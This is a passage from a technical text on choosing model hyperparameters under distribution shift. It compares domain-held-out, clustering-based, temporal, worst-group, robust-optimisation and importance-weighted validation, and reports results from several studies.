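where $\bar{A}(\lambda)$ is the average over the $m$ source domains. The second term is the standard deviation between domains, so the rule favours configurations that do about equally well everywhere. A configuration with scores of 80%, 70% and 60% gets 61.8, while one that scores 68% in every domain gets 68. In practice, Zaveri computed this value for three training seeds and averaged them.

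The test used TerraIncognita, which has four camera locations, and SVIRO, which shows the interiors of ten car models. Neither collection had been used in the design. Each location or car model was the target once, giving 14 targets. The table shows the difference in target accuracy between the new rule and pooled validation, in percentage points.

| | Difference | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
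| TerraIncognita | +0.444 | 2 | 2 |
| SVIRO | −0.251 | 3 | 7 |
| Both, with equal weight | +0.097 | 5 | 9 |

The 95% interval for the combined difference runs from −0.685 to +0.960, so the study showed neither that the rule helps nor that the two methods are equally good. If pooled validation had about the same regret here as on the eight development targets (0.94 points), even a perfect rule could gain only about a point, which is too small an effect to measure well with 14 targets.

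Some individual tasks also showed larger differences than the average. The new rule gained 2.7 points at one camera location, where accuracy had been only about 20%, and lost 4.3 points on one car model. Training noise contributes to these figures, because in 11 of the 14 tasks the sign of the difference changed between the five seeds Zaveri used for the final models.

All 14 configurations that the rule selected had a higher $R$ than the one pooled validation chose, but only five did better on the target. The rule's choices from ranks 2 to 8 of the pooled ranking had five wins and three losses, while all six from ranks 9 to 16 lost. In a later comparison across all four collections, shorter shortlists of two, four and eight configurations all did slightly worse than pooled validation on average.

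That comparison included nine domain-aware rules. Only two had a positive average effect, of 0.09 and 0.06 points, and none met the criteria that Zaveri had set for further testing. Choosing the best rule on three collections and applying it to the fourth lost 0.43 points on average. Tuning the selection rule therefore had the same problem as tuning the model, because a rule that worked on some datasets did not reliably work on others.

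### Correlation and regret on the development targets

The development data suggest why the rules gained so little. For VLCS and Office-Home, Zaveri knew the target accuracy of all 64 configurations. The table shows the average Spearman correlation between each of three source scores and target accuracy, and the regret of choosing the configuration with the highest score.

| Source score | Correlation, VLCS | Correlation, Office-Home | Average regret (points) |
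|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled validation | 0.806 | 0.941 | 0.943 |
| Leave-one-domain-out mean | 0.668 | 0.980 | 2.063 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 0.524 | 0.969 | 1.161 |

Leaving out domains gave a better ranking on Office-Home and a worse one on VLCS, so neither approach is better in general. The correlations also predict regret poorly. Subtracting the standard deviation lowered the correlation on both collections but nearly halved the regret of the leave-one-domain-out mean. A score can separate good configurations from bad ones and still misorder the best few, as in the earlier example with failed configurations.

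Zaveri suggests several explanations for the mismatch between source and target results, but the experiments do not distinguish between them. The first is that the shifts between source domains may not resemble the shift to the target. A configuration that transfers well from photographs to paintings may not transfer well to sketches. Colored MNIST is the extreme case, because colour predicts the label in the same direction in both source domains and in the opposite direction in the target.

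A second explanation is that the validation models train on one domain fewer than the final model. With four domains in total, the validation models train on two and the final model on three, and the best weight decay or learning rate for two domains may not be the best for three. For SVIRO, the validation models train on eight domains and the final model on nine, so this problem should be smaller. The rule did no better on SVIRO than on TerraIncognita, which counts slightly against this explanation, but the two collections differ in many other ways.

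The third is noise. If three domain scores have independent errors, each with a standard error of one point, their average has a standard error of 0.58 points. The standard error of their minimum is about 0.75 points if the domains are equally difficult, and 1 point if one is much harder than the rest. A rule that relies on the worst domain, or on the spread between domains, may therefore select a configuration because of luck in a single domain.

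The extra validation also takes computation. For the 14 test targets, pooled validation needed 2,688 training runs, and the new rule needed another 4,896. A developer could have used the extra runs to test more configurations, or more seeds for each one. Zaveri did not compare the methods with equal computation.

### Splits that maximise the mismatch

Holding out a domain requires a domain label for every example, and those labels may not capture the differences that matter. A hospital's name, for instance, does not indicate how its laboratory prepared the tissue samples. Napoli and White (2025), in *Clustering-Based Validation Splits for Model Selection under Domain Shift*, instead split the data with an algorithm that makes the training and validation sets as different as possible.

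They measure the difference with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). This maps every example to a point in a feature space and takes the distance between the average positions of the two sets. If $S$ is the source data, $T$ the training set and $V$ the validation set, then

$$\text{MMD}(T,V)^2 = \frac{|S|}{|T|\,|V|}\,\big[\text{SS}(S) - \text{SS}(T) - \text{SS}(V)\big],$$

where SS is the sum of squared distances from a set's own average. The developer fixes the sizes of the sets, and $\text{SS}(S)$ doesn't depend on the split. Making the two sets as different as possible is therefore the same as making each one as compact as possible. That is the standard clustering problem known as k-means, here with two clusters. The algorithm runs as follows:

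1. Pass the source examples through a network and record the features it computes just before its final layer.
2. Start with any division into two sets of the required sizes.
3. Compute the distance from every example to the centre of each set.
4. Reassign the examples so that the total distance is as small as possible, with the condition that every class contributes the same share of its examples to the validation set. The developer can impose the same condition on domains.
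5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the assignment stops changing.

Without the condition in step 4, the algorithm might put different classes in different sets. The algorithm always ends, but it may find only a local optimum.

The worked example with the two configurations shows how this could help with a confound. In the source data, 5% of each class conflicts with the confound. Suppose the validation set takes a fifth of each class and the algorithm separates examples by background. One class's validation examples then all have the background that is usual for that class. The other class contributes every example it has with that same background, and these conflicting cases make up a quarter of its validation examples. Conflicting cases are therefore 12.5% of the whole validation set instead of 5%. Configuration A would score 89.9% and configuration B 92.0%, so the search would now correctly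 pick B. This calculation assumes that the models stay the same, but the training set would lose many of its conflicting cases, which could make every model rely more on the background.

Napoli and White report that their splits consistently gave better results than other splits across a range of datasets and training algorithms. They tested them both with no target data and with unlabelled target data available during training. They also found that a larger MMD between training and validation sets was associated with higher accuracy on the target. These results are more encouraging than Zaveri's, but the two studies tested different rules. Zaveri kept the recorded domains and changed how to score them, while Napoli and White changed which examples to hold out. An independent test on datasets that the designers did not use would help show whether the advantage is general.

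The theory behind the method bounds the validation error by the training error, plus the MMD, plus a term that is small only if a single model can do well on both sets. That term can be large if the relation between inputs and labels differs between the sets. The largest difference in the features may also be irrelevant to deployment. For example, if half of a set of photographs are dark and half are bright, the algorithm may split them by brightness. The search will then favour configurations that cope with changes in light, even if what changes at deployment is the camera angle.

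A developer with only one source domain can also create a shift artificially. *Crafting Distribution Shifts for Validation and Training in Single Source Domain Generalization* describes a validation set made by applying a wide range of alterations to the source images. Compared with ordinary validation, using this set to choose between training methods raised target accuracy by 15.4% in relative terms, but using it to choose a learning rate raised accuracy by only 1.6%. On Kutlusan and Li's medical images, source validation was likewise much less reliable for choosing the type of model than for choosing the learning rate. Artificial alterations can help only with shifts that resemble one of them.

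### Successive periods

When a model will be used on future data, the natural unit to hold out is a period of time. HyperTime, Zhang and colleagues' method for data that change over time, divides the source data into successive periods and computes a validation loss for each. It first keeps every configuration whose average loss is within a set tolerance of the lowest (1% in their experiments). Among these, it selects the one with the lowest loss in its worst period.

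For example, suppose three configurations have average losses of 10.00, 10.08 and 10.50, and worst-period losses of 16, 13 and 11. With a tolerance of 1%, only the first two qualify, because the third's average loss is 5% above the lowest. HyperTime picks the second, since its worst-period loss is 3 lower than the first's, although its average loss is 0.08 higher.

The justification rests on the assumption that the future will resemble one of the past periods, though the developer does not know which. The configuration with the best average might do very badly in that period. Zhang and colleagues prove an upper bound on the expected future loss that limits this risk, as long as the tolerance is wide enough to admit the configuration that is best for that period. The developer cannot check this condition in advance because the period is unknown.

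The experiments used ensembles of decision trees on three tabular datasets to compare HyperTime with the default settings and three ordinary search methods. The ordinary searches minimised average loss, and the conventional validation sets were random samples of the data. The table shows average test loss in later periods; lower is better.

| | Default | Ordinary searches | HyperTime |
|---|---|---|---|
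| Ship power use | 1,240 | 1,476 to 1,967 | 1,109 |
| City temperature | 1.153 | 1.071 to 1.093 | 1.064 |
| Electricity | 0.170 | 0.174 to 0.178 | 0.165 |

On two of the three datasets, ordinary tuning did worse than the default. On the ship data, it raised the loss by 19% to 59%, while HyperTime lowered it by 11%. HyperTime also reduced the loss in the worst test period from 1,936 to 1,397. The evidence from the electricity data is much weaker, because results varied far more between seeds than between methods. On a set of American school yearbook photographs, HyperTime averaged 84.6% accuracy, compared with 83.6% to 83.9% for the ordinary searches.

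Further experiments tested the two parts of the method separately. Replacing random validation sets with successive periods improved results on the electricity and ship data, both for HyperTime and for an ordinary search that used only the average loss. Searches that used only the loss in the worst period, or ranked it ahead of the average loss, did worse than HyperTime. Zaveri similarly found that giving the worst domain half the weight brought no gain. With a 1% tolerance, the loss in the worst period is used only to choose between configurations with nearly equal average losses, so noise in a single period can have less effect on the choice.

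HyperTime's models can train on data from after the periods used to validate them, which in one respect makes those periods easier to predict than the future. In the cross-validation version, the model for each period trains on all the others, including later ones. Another version saves compute by training a single model. Its validation sets come from the end of each period, and its training data include later periods. In deployment, a model has only earlier data. A developer can imitate this by training on everything before a given date and validating on what follows, although the models for the earliest dates will have little data to learn from.

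### Which data to hold out

The right unit to hold out depends on what will be new in deployment. If a hospital will use a model on its own future patients, splitting by patient is necessary, and holding out other hospitals may favour configurations that give up useful local detail. If the model will go to new hospitals, a patient-level split is too easy a test. When both the place and the time will change, a validation set from a later period at a held-out hospital is closest to deployment, but it leaves less data for training and makes the scores noisier.

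Past periods are more useful for changes that recur, such as seasons or swings in demand, than for changes that continue in one direction. The roadside gas sensor is older in deployment than in any earlier period, so no past period shows the full effect of its ageing. The most recent period probably comes closest, but averaging over all the periods hides its result.

The same reasoning applies to extrapolation. In the engineering benchmark, every validation case lay within the source range. For the concrete data, a developer could instead train on the younger samples and validate on the oldest ones available. That would test whether a configuration extrapolates, but over a shorter distance than deployment requires. It would not show how the configuration performs if the relation between age and strength changes beyond the oldest samples.

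No split of the source data helps when a confound perfectly predicts the class. In the first COVID-19 dataset that DeGrave and colleagues built, holding out either of the two image collections would leave a training set with only one class. Clustering would not find conflicting cases either, because the dataset contains none. Before holding out domains, a developer should count the examples of each class in every domain. If some domains contain only one class, the validation set needs labelled examples from somewhere else.

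## Scoring configurations by group and by worst case

A developer who knows which feature is the confound can keep an ordinary validation split and change the score instead. Average accuracy favoured configuration A because conflicting cases made up only 5% of the validation set. If the developer scores each group separately, small groups count as much as large ones.

### Worst-group selection

Worst-group selection keeps the configuration whose weakest group does best:

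$$\hat{\lambda} = \arg\max_{\lambda \in \Lambda}\; \min_{g \in G}\; \text{acc}_g(\lambda),$$

where $G$ is the set of groups and $\text{acc}_g(\lambda)$ is the accuracy on the validation examples in group $g$. Configuration A is 40% accurate on conflicting cases and B is 85% accurate. If both do equally well on the two classes, these are their worst-group accuracies, and B wins by 45 points. The result would be the same if 99% of the source cases agreed with the confound, because group sizes do not enter the score.

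Worst-group accuracy depends only on the weakest group. Suppose a configuration C is 88% accurate on both agreeing and conflicting cases. It beats B on worst-group accuracy, but in deployment, where half the cases agree, C scores 88% and B scores 89%. A developer who has some idea of the deployment mix can instead weight each group's accuracy by its expected share, which in this example means equal weights and favours B.

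High worst-group accuracy can also come with more false alarms. All the examples in a group have the same label, so accuracy on a group of sick patients is the share of them that the model detects. A model that labels more patients as sick will detect more of the sick ones, but will also be wrong about more healthy ones. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained over 10,000 models on twelve datasets. They found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision, where precision is the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct.

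### Sampling error in small groups

A validation set of 1,000 examples contains only 50 conflicting ones. If a configuration is 85% accurate on conflicting examples, its measured accuracy on those 50 has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Splitting them by class leaves 25 examples in each group and raises the standard error to about 7 points.

That is precise enough to tell A from B, but not to separate configurations with similar accuracy. If two configurations have true accuracies of 85% and 82% on conflicting cases, and their errors are independent, a search that scores them on 50 such cases picks the worse one about a third of the time. Reducing the standard error to 1 point would take 1,275 conflicting cases. A random sample of the source data would need 25,500 examples to include that many, so it usually takes less work to look for conflicting cases deliberately.

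A long search makes the winning score less reliable. If 100 configurations were all 85% accurate on conflicting cases, with independent errors, the best of them would score about 96% on the 50 examples by luck. The developer needs fresh conflicting cases to measure the selected model's accuracy.

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, tested how small the validation set can be. They tuned their training method on Waterbirds by worst-group accuracy, first with all 1,199 validation images and then with fewer. Worst-group test accuracy was 86.7% with the full set, 84.0% with a fifth, 86.9% with a tenth and 76.0% with a twentieth. On CelebA, it stayed at 81% or above as the validation set shrank to 993 images, a twentieth of its original size.

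These results are probably too optimistic for a randomly drawn validation set. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, point out that this method and others like it were tuned on validation sets in which the small groups are well represented. The smallest group makes up 1.2% of the Waterbirds training set, and at that rate a tenth of the validation set (119 images) would include only one or two examples from that group.

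### How much of the gain comes from selection

Some training methods for raising worst-group accuracy need no group labels for the training data, but their developers still used group labels in validation to choose the hyperparameters. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) measured how much these validation labels matter on Waterbirds, CelebA and two text datasets. In one text dataset, the model decides whether one sentence contradicts another, and negation words are the confound. In the other, it detects toxic comments, and the confound is the mention of particular demographic groups.

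For each method and dataset, they tried 50 random combinations of hyperparameters and also selected the epoch at which to stop. The table compares ordinary training with three of the other methods:

- **Just Train Twice** trains a network briefly, then trains a second one on data in which the first network's mistakes appear many times.
- **Group subsampling** discards training examples until all groups are the same size.
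- **Group DRO** (distributionally robust optimisation) gives more weight during training to the groups with the highest loss.

The figures are worst-group test accuracies, averaged over the four datasets. The last column follows from the drops that Idrissi and colleagues report.

| Training method | Group labels in training | Selected by worst-group accuracy | Selected by average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
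| Ordinary training | No | 73.5% | 57.9% |
| Just Train Twice | No | 74.1% | 54.4% |
| Group subsampling | Yes | 78.8% | 68.4% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 80.5% | 65.6% |

The selection score mattered more than the training method. Ordinary training with selection by worst-group accuracy did better than group DRO with selection by average accuracy. Switching from ordinary training with average selection to group DRO with worst-group selection gained 22.6 points. About 15 of those points came from the change in selection, regardless of which change came first.

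Regularisation explains part of the difference. When Idrissi and colleagues considered only models with weak weight decay and no early stopping, ordinary training lost 9.4 points and group DRO lost 10.3, even with worst-group selection, while group subsampling lost only 1.5. Liu and colleagues similarly found that tuning for average accuracy usually led to weaker weight decay and longer training. Tuning this way reduced the worst-group accuracy of Just Train Twice from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA.

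Liu and colleagues reported that Just Train Twice gained an average of 16.2 points over ordinary training, while Idrissi and colleagues found a gain of 0.6. Most of the difference comes from the baseline. On CelebA, ordinary training had a worst-group accuracy of 47.2% in the first paper and 79.7% in the second. Both teams tuned it by worst-group accuracy, so the results probably differ because the teams searched different settings. A new method can therefore look much better than ordinary training only because ordinary training was tuned over too narrow a range of settings.

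When the validation data have no group labels, some of these methods do worse than ordinary training. *Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations* (Arefin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares published CelebA results in this setting. Worst-group accuracy was 47.7% for ordinary training, 40.6% for Just Train Twice and 24.4% for Learning from Failure, which also trains a second network with more weight on the first network's mistakes.

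Other methods depended less on group labels in validation. MaskTune, which hides the parts of each image that a first model relied on, reached 78.0%. Arefin and colleagues' method finds recurring visual elements, such as water or trees, and balances how often the network sees them in training. It reached 81.1% when selected by average accuracy and 88.0% when selected by the true groups. On Waterbirds, it reached 90.6% with either selection method. The choice of selection score can matter less when the training method already weakens the confound.

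Group-labelled validation data can also be used to retrain part of the model. Kirichenko and colleagues trained ordinary networks on a version of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird type in 95% of cases. Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7% when they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey. The networks had learned to recognise the birds, but their last layer gave too much weight to the background.

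Their remedy is to keep the rest of the network fixed and retrain the last layer on held-out data with groups of equal size. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2024) collects results in which this method had a worst-group accuracy of 92.9% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA. Group DRO, which needs group labels for the whole training set, had 91.4% and 88.9%. A developer who has paid for group labels can therefore use some of the labelled examples for retraining and the rest for selection.

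Most of these experiments used ResNet-50 image networks or BERT text models, which are small by current standards, and involved confounds the researchers already knew about. They are good evidence that earlier comparisons attributed gains from selection to training methods, but the size of the effect may differ in larger models.

### Selection without group labels

Group labels are expensive, and a developer can only add them for a confound that somebody has noticed. Worst-class accuracy, the accuracy on the class where the model does worst, is an alternative that needs only class labels. Yang and colleagues tested it as a rule for when to stop training. The table shows how many points of worst-group test accuracy each rule lost compared with the best stopping point. The last column averages six datasets, including the three shown.

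| Score used to choose the stopping point | CelebA | CheXpert (chest X-rays) | MetaShift (cats and dogs) | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-class accuracy | 5.0 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Balanced accuracy | 4.4 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Overall accuracy | 18.6 | 30.9 | 1.9 | 15.0 |

Worst-class accuracy helps when the weakest group belongs to a rare class. In the CelebA training set, blond men are 0.9% of all examples but 5.7% of the blond examples, so they count for more when blond people are scored separately. A model that rarely predicts "blond" also does badly on blond women, which lowers the class score further. On MetaShift, which has a confound but classes of roughly similar size, worst-class accuracy did only slightly better than overall accuracy.

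In the worked example, the classes are equally common and A is equally accurate on both. Its worst-class accuracy is therefore 94.15%, the same as its average accuracy, and the search still picks A over B. Worst-class accuracy is quick to compute and worth checking, but a good result does not rule out a shortcut.

A second approach infers the groups from the data. Roburin, Corbière and colleagues (2022), in *Take One Gram of Neural Features, Get Enhanced Group Robustness*, use visual style:

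1. Train a network briefly, so that it picks up the easy features.
2. For each image, record which of the network's features tend to occur together. This captures colours and textures more than the arrangement of objects.
3. Cluster the training images by these records, and assign each validation image to one of the clusters.
4. Treat each combination of cluster and class as a group, and select the configuration with the best accuracy on its worst group.

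On Waterbirds, choosing hyperparameters with inferred groups gave a worst-group accuracy of 85.3%, the same as choosing them with true groups. On CelebA, inferred groups gave 80.3% and true groups 77.9%. The hyperparameters chosen with true groups came from an earlier study that had tuned them for group DRO, so the CelebA result does not show that inferred groups are better than true ones. Roburin and colleagues also point out that two other methods presented as needing no group labels had reused those hyperparameters, and so relied on group labels indirectly.

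Ghaznavi and colleagues infer groups from a trained network's predictions. Their method divides the validation examples into two parts so that the relation between predictions and true labels differs as much as possible between the parts. It then splits each part by class and selects the configuration with the highest accuracy on its worst group. The table compares worst-group test accuracy under this selection and under selection by true groups, using the same training method. UrbanCars is an image dataset with two confounds, the background and the objects near the car.

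| | Inferred groups | True groups |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.4% | 89.4% |
| CelebA | 85.3% | 84.6% |
| UrbanCars | 82.1% | 83.5% |

The inferred parts do not need to match the true groups exactly. On datasets with confounds, the share of examples from the small group differed between the two parts by 28.7 percentage points on average. In the worked example, a split with that difference could have 30% conflicting cases in one part and 1.3% in the other. In the first part, A would score 79.9% and B 90.6%, so the search would pick B.

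The method fails when the division does not separate the groups. On the two text datasets that Idrissi and colleagues also used, the difference was only about 1 to 2 points for the classes Ghaznavi and colleagues report. Ghaznavi and colleagues suggest that the attributes defining these text groups predict the label too weakly to affect the network's last layer much, so its predictions cannot be used to separate the groups. In the worked example, a difference of 1 point might mean parts with 5.5% and 4.5% conflicting cases. A would still have the higher score in both, because B scores higher only when conflicting cases exceed 8.2%.

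Other ways of inferring groups have their own weaknesses. Arefin and colleagues look for visual elements that occupy separate regions of an image. They suggest that their method helps less when the confound is a digit's colour because the colour and shape occupy the same region. With those digits, selection by inferred groups gave a worst-group accuracy of 73.5%, compared with 79.0% for true groups.

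True group labels can also mislead a search if the data contain a second, unlabelled confound. Suppose a developer groups photographs by background, but the camera used also predicts the class. If the camera predicts the class correctly for most examples in every background group, as it may, the worst-group score can favour a configuration that relies on the camera signal.

Ghaznavi and colleagues tested this on images with two confounds, one labelled and the other, colour, unlabelled. When colour agreed with the class in 95% of cases, retraining the last layer on groups defined only by the labelled confound gave a worst-group accuracy 34.55 points lower than retraining with both labelled. Their own method did better, and it did best when they selected its settings using inferred groups instead of the incomplete true ones. The result comes from one artificial dataset, but it is a reason to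 compare the two kinds of selection when a developer suspects unlabelled confounds.

### Validation sets that remove or reverse a confound

A developer can also build a neutral validation set, in which half the cases of each class agree with the confound and half conflict, so the confound no longer predicts the label. A reversed set, in which most cases conflict, can reward the opposite shortcut, even though it may look like a stricter test.

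The opposite shortcut can arise when a developer tunes a method such as Just Train Twice. Suppose the first network's mistakes are exactly the conflicting 5% of the training data. Including each of them 19 times would balance the data. Idrissi and colleagues' search allowed up to 100 copies, which would make conflicting cases 84% of the training set, so a network could learn to predict the opposite of what the confound suggests. Let configuration D be such a network, with 50% accuracy on agreeing cases and 96% on conflicting ones.

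| | Source set (95% agree) | Neutral set (50% agree) | Reversed set (5% agree) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration A | 94.2% | 68.5% | 42.9% |
| Configuration B | 92.6% | 89.0% | 85.4% |
| Configuration D | 52.3% | 73.0% | 93.7% |

Configuration A scores highest on the source set and D on the reversed set. B scores highest only on the neutral set. In deployment, D is 16 points worse than B. A reversed set is still useful alongside the source set, because the change in score between the two shows how much a configuration relies on the confound, and in which direction. From the source set to the reversed set, A falls by 51 points, B falls by 7, and D rises by 41.

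If the source data contain some conflicting cases, the developer can compute a neutral score without collecting new data. The developer can discard agreeing cases until the two kinds are equally common. With 1,000 validation examples, that leaves 50 of each kind, and B's score has a standard error of about 3.1 points. Keeping all the examples and giving the two kinds equal total weight lowers the standard error to about 2.6 points. The improvement is small because most of the noise comes from the 50 conflicting cases, which both methods use.

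When there are too few conflicting cases, the developer can edit images to create more. The edits should keep the confounding feature but break its relation to the label, because removing the feature altogether can hide the problem. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained a network on images in which the background always matched the bird type. On grey backgrounds, its worst-group accuracy was 94%, about the same as that of the network trained with 95% matching. On ordinary backgrounds, it was only 38.4%, 35 points lower than the other network's. A search that validated on grey backgrounds would therefore have scored the two networks about equally.

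Editing also changes images in other ways. ImageNet-9, a set of photographs in nine classes, has test versions with swapped backgrounds. Arefin and colleagues report that ordinary training reached 97.9% accuracy on the original images, 90.5% when the new background came from another image of the same class, and 79.2% when it came from a random image. Much of the first drop of 7.4 points is probably due to the editing itself, since the background still matched the class. The further drop of 11.3 points is a better measure of reliance on the background. A developer who uses edited images should include a same-class control, or the search may favour configurations that cope well with the editing.

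### Optimising for a set of distributions

Worst-group selection prepares for any mix of the groups, including mixes that will never occur. A developer may instead be able to say roughly how far deployment could differ from the source. Distributionally robust Bayesian optimisation builds that judgement into the search. Let $f(\lambda, c)$ be the accuracy of configuration $\lambda$ in condition $c$, such as a group, a hospital or a season. The search looks for

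$$\max_{\lambda \in \Lambda}\; \min_{w \in U}\; \mathbb{E}_{c \sim w}\,[f(\lambda, c)].$$

Here $w$ is a distribution over the conditions, and $U$, the uncertainty set, contains all the distributions the developer wants to prepare for. $U$ often contains every distribution within a chosen distance of the source mix.

Ordinary Bayesian optimisation predicts one score for each configuration, while the robust version predicts one for each pair of configuration and condition. For each configuration, the robust version finds the distribution in $U$ that gives the lowest expected score, using optimistic predictions for conditions where the score is uncertain. It then tries the configuration whose lowest expected score is highest.

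If $U$ contains only the source distribution, the objective is ordinary average accuracy. If it contains every mix of the groups, the objective is worst-group accuracy, because a weighted average cannot be lower than its lowest component. Sets between these extremes can lead to different choices. In the worked example, a distribution is simply the share of cases that agree with the confound:

| Agreeing share in $U$ | A, lowest score | B, lowest score | C, lowest score | Selected |
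|---|---|---|---|---|
| 93–97% | 93.0% | 92.4% | 88.0% | A |
| 40–60% | 62.8% | 88.2% | 88.0% | B |
| 0–100% | 40.0% | 85.0% | 88.0% | C |

If the deployment distribution is in $U$, the lowest score is a guaranteed minimum for performance in deployment, apart from sampling error. The first set does not contain the true share of 50%, so its figure of 93.0% for A is not a guarantee, and A scores 68.5% in deployment. Enlarging the set will not help if it still omits the condition that changes. For instance, a set covering every mix of hospitals does not protect against a new scanner that none of them uses.

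The last set includes the true share but is wider than necessary. Preparing for mixes that do not occur leads to choosing C, which is 1 point worse than B in deployment. If deployment resembled the source, with 95% of cases agreeing, C would be 4.6 points worse than B.

Experiments with robust training show how large that disadvantage can be. Liu and colleagues tested a method that minimises the average loss on the fraction of training examples with the highest loss. Its uncertainty set therefore includes many subsets that do not correspond to any real group. On CelebA, a fraction of 0.85% gave the best worst-group validation accuracy. The table compares the method at that setting with group DRO, which considers only mixes of the four labelled groups.

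| CelebA | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.6% | 47.2% |
| Any 0.85% of the examples | 82.5% | 64.4% |
| Mixes of the four groups | 92.9% | 88.9% |

The wider set lowered average accuracy by 13.1 points and protected the weakest group much less. Liu and colleagues found that its high-loss examples often came from other groups and changed from one stage of training to the next. On Waterbirds, the same method lowered average accuracy by only 1.3 points, although its worst-group accuracy was still 15.5 points below that of group DRO. These results come from training, where the worst case affects every update, so average accuracy could fall less in a hyperparameter search. A developer can also limit the drop directly by considering only configurations whose average loss is close to the lowest, as HyperTime does.

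## Tuning with data from the deployment setting

A developer who has data from deployment can tune for the shift that occurs there instead of for a range of possible shifts. Inputs usually arrive before labels. A hospital can export X-rays from a new scanner straight away, but it can't use them to measure a model's accuracy until somebody has diagnosed the patients.

### Importance-weighted validation

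Unlabelled deployment inputs show which kinds of case are common in use, so a developer can give those cases more weight in the source validation set. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, multiply each validation loss by the ratio of the input's deployment density to its source density:

$$L_{\text{IW}}(\lambda) = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{(x,y)\in V} w(x)\,\ell(h_\lambda(x),y), \qquad w(x)=\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}.$$

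An input that is three times as common in deployment as in the source counts three times. The expected value of one term shows why this works:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p}\big[w(x)\,\ell\big] = \iint \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,\ell(h_\lambda(x),y)\,p(x)\,p(y\mid x)\,dy\,dx = \iint \ell(h_\lambda(x),y)\,q(x)\,p(y\mid x)\,dy\,dx.$$

The source density cancels. If $p(y \mid x)$ is the same in deployment, the result is the deployment loss $L_{\text{dep}}(\lambda)$, so the estimate is unbiased. This also requires that the developer knows the density ratio, that the ratio is finite wherever deployment inputs occur, and that the model was not trained on the validation examples. The proof holds for any loss, type of model or training method. It applies only to a configuration fixed in advance, so the best score from a long search is still too optimistic.

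In one simulation, Sugiyama and colleagues fitted a straight line to a curve. The 150 training inputs were centred on 1 and the test inputs on 2, so only three or four training inputs would typically lie above 2. The search chose one of eleven levels for how strongly training should favour inputs common in the test set. Over 1,000 repetitions, weighted cross-validation led to an average test error of 0.077, close to the 0.069 of the best possible choices, while ordinary cross-validation led to 0.356. The results were similar when the researchers estimated the densities, using 100 unlabelled test inputs.

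In the worked example of configurations A and B, agreeing cases make up 95% of the source and 50% of deployment, so each gets a weight of 0.5/0.95, or 0.526. Each conflicting case gets 0.5/0.05, or 10. A's weighted accuracy is 0.95 × 0.526 × 97% + 0.05 × 10 × 40% = 68.5%, and B's is 89%. These equal their deployment accuracies, and the search picks B.

The weighted score is noisier, however, because a few examples carry much of the weight. A common measure of this is the effective sample size. For 1,000 validation examples it is

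$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{1000^2}{950 \times 0.526^2 + 50 \times 10^2} \approx 190.$$

The 1,000 source examples therefore carry about as much information as 190 labelled examples from deployment. By the same measure, the 150 training inputs in the simulation are equivalent to only about 10. Weighted selection still worked in the simulation, probably because the candidates differed so much in test error. It would be less reliable for choosing between configurations with similar scores.

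### What the weights cannot correct

Under extrapolation, as in the concrete data, the true ratio is zero for the whole validation set, so reweighting leaves no usable examples. The problem is easier to miss when the overlap is partial. If 40% of deployment inputs lie outside the source range, the weighted score reflects only the other 60%. The true weights would then average 0.6 over the source instead of 1, but a method that rescales its weights to average 1 would hide this shortfall. Sugiyama and colleagues call their setting "weak" extrapolation because the source has a few examples in the deployment region.

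Weighting fails in a different way when the relation between inputs and labels changes. For the roadside sensor, the weights could look reasonable, but the weighted score would still be based on the old relation between readings and gas levels.

The calculation for A and B makes confounds look easier to deal with than they are. Suppose A and B classify images like those in Waterbirds. In both source and deployment, half the images have water backgrounds and half show waterbirds, but the combinations of bird and background occur at different rates. A ratio based on the background alone is 1 for every image, so weighting leaves the scores at 94.15% and 92.6%, and the search still picks A. To arrive at weights of 0.526 and 10, the method that estimates the ratio has to recognise both the background and the bird, and recognising the bird is the task the classifier itself is supposed to learn.

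Even perfect weights would fail on images where the bird is hard to identify. In the source, an unclear bird on water is probably a waterbird, but in deployment the water carries no information about the label, so the same image has a different probability of showing a waterbird. Tanaka and colleagues' formal definition of a shortcut describes this situation, in which $p(y \mid x)$ changes and weights based on inputs cannot correct the score.

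### Several labelled sources

A developer with labelled data from several hospitals can weight each hospital's examples towards the deployment distribution. A hospital that differs greatly from the target then produces a few enormous weights, which can make the combined score very noisy. Nomura and Saito (2021), in *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization under Multi-Source Covariate Shift*, reduce this noise by also weighting the sources:

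$$\hat{L}(\lambda) = \sum_j \alpha_j \sum_{i=1}^{n_j} w_j(x_i)\,\ell(h_\lambda(x_i),y_i), \qquad \alpha_j \propto \frac{1}{D_j}, \qquad \sum_j \alpha_j n_j = 1.$$

Here $n_j$ is the number of examples from source $j$, and $D_j$ is the variance of a single weighted loss from that source. They prove that no other fixed weighting of the sources gives an unbiased estimate with lower variance.

Their numerical example has two possible inputs, on which a configuration has losses of 10 and 1. The first input makes up 80% of the target, 20% of one source and 90% of the other. With one example from each source, equal weighting gives a variance of 64.27. Dropping the dissimilar source achieves nearly all the possible improvement, reducing the variance to 4.27, compared with 4.21 for the optimal weights.

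The density ratios are unknown, so Nomura and Saito fit a function $s(x)$ to each one. The squared error of this function can be expanded as

$$\mathbb{E}_p\big[(w-s)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}_p\big[s^2\big] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_q\big[s\big] + \text{constant},$$

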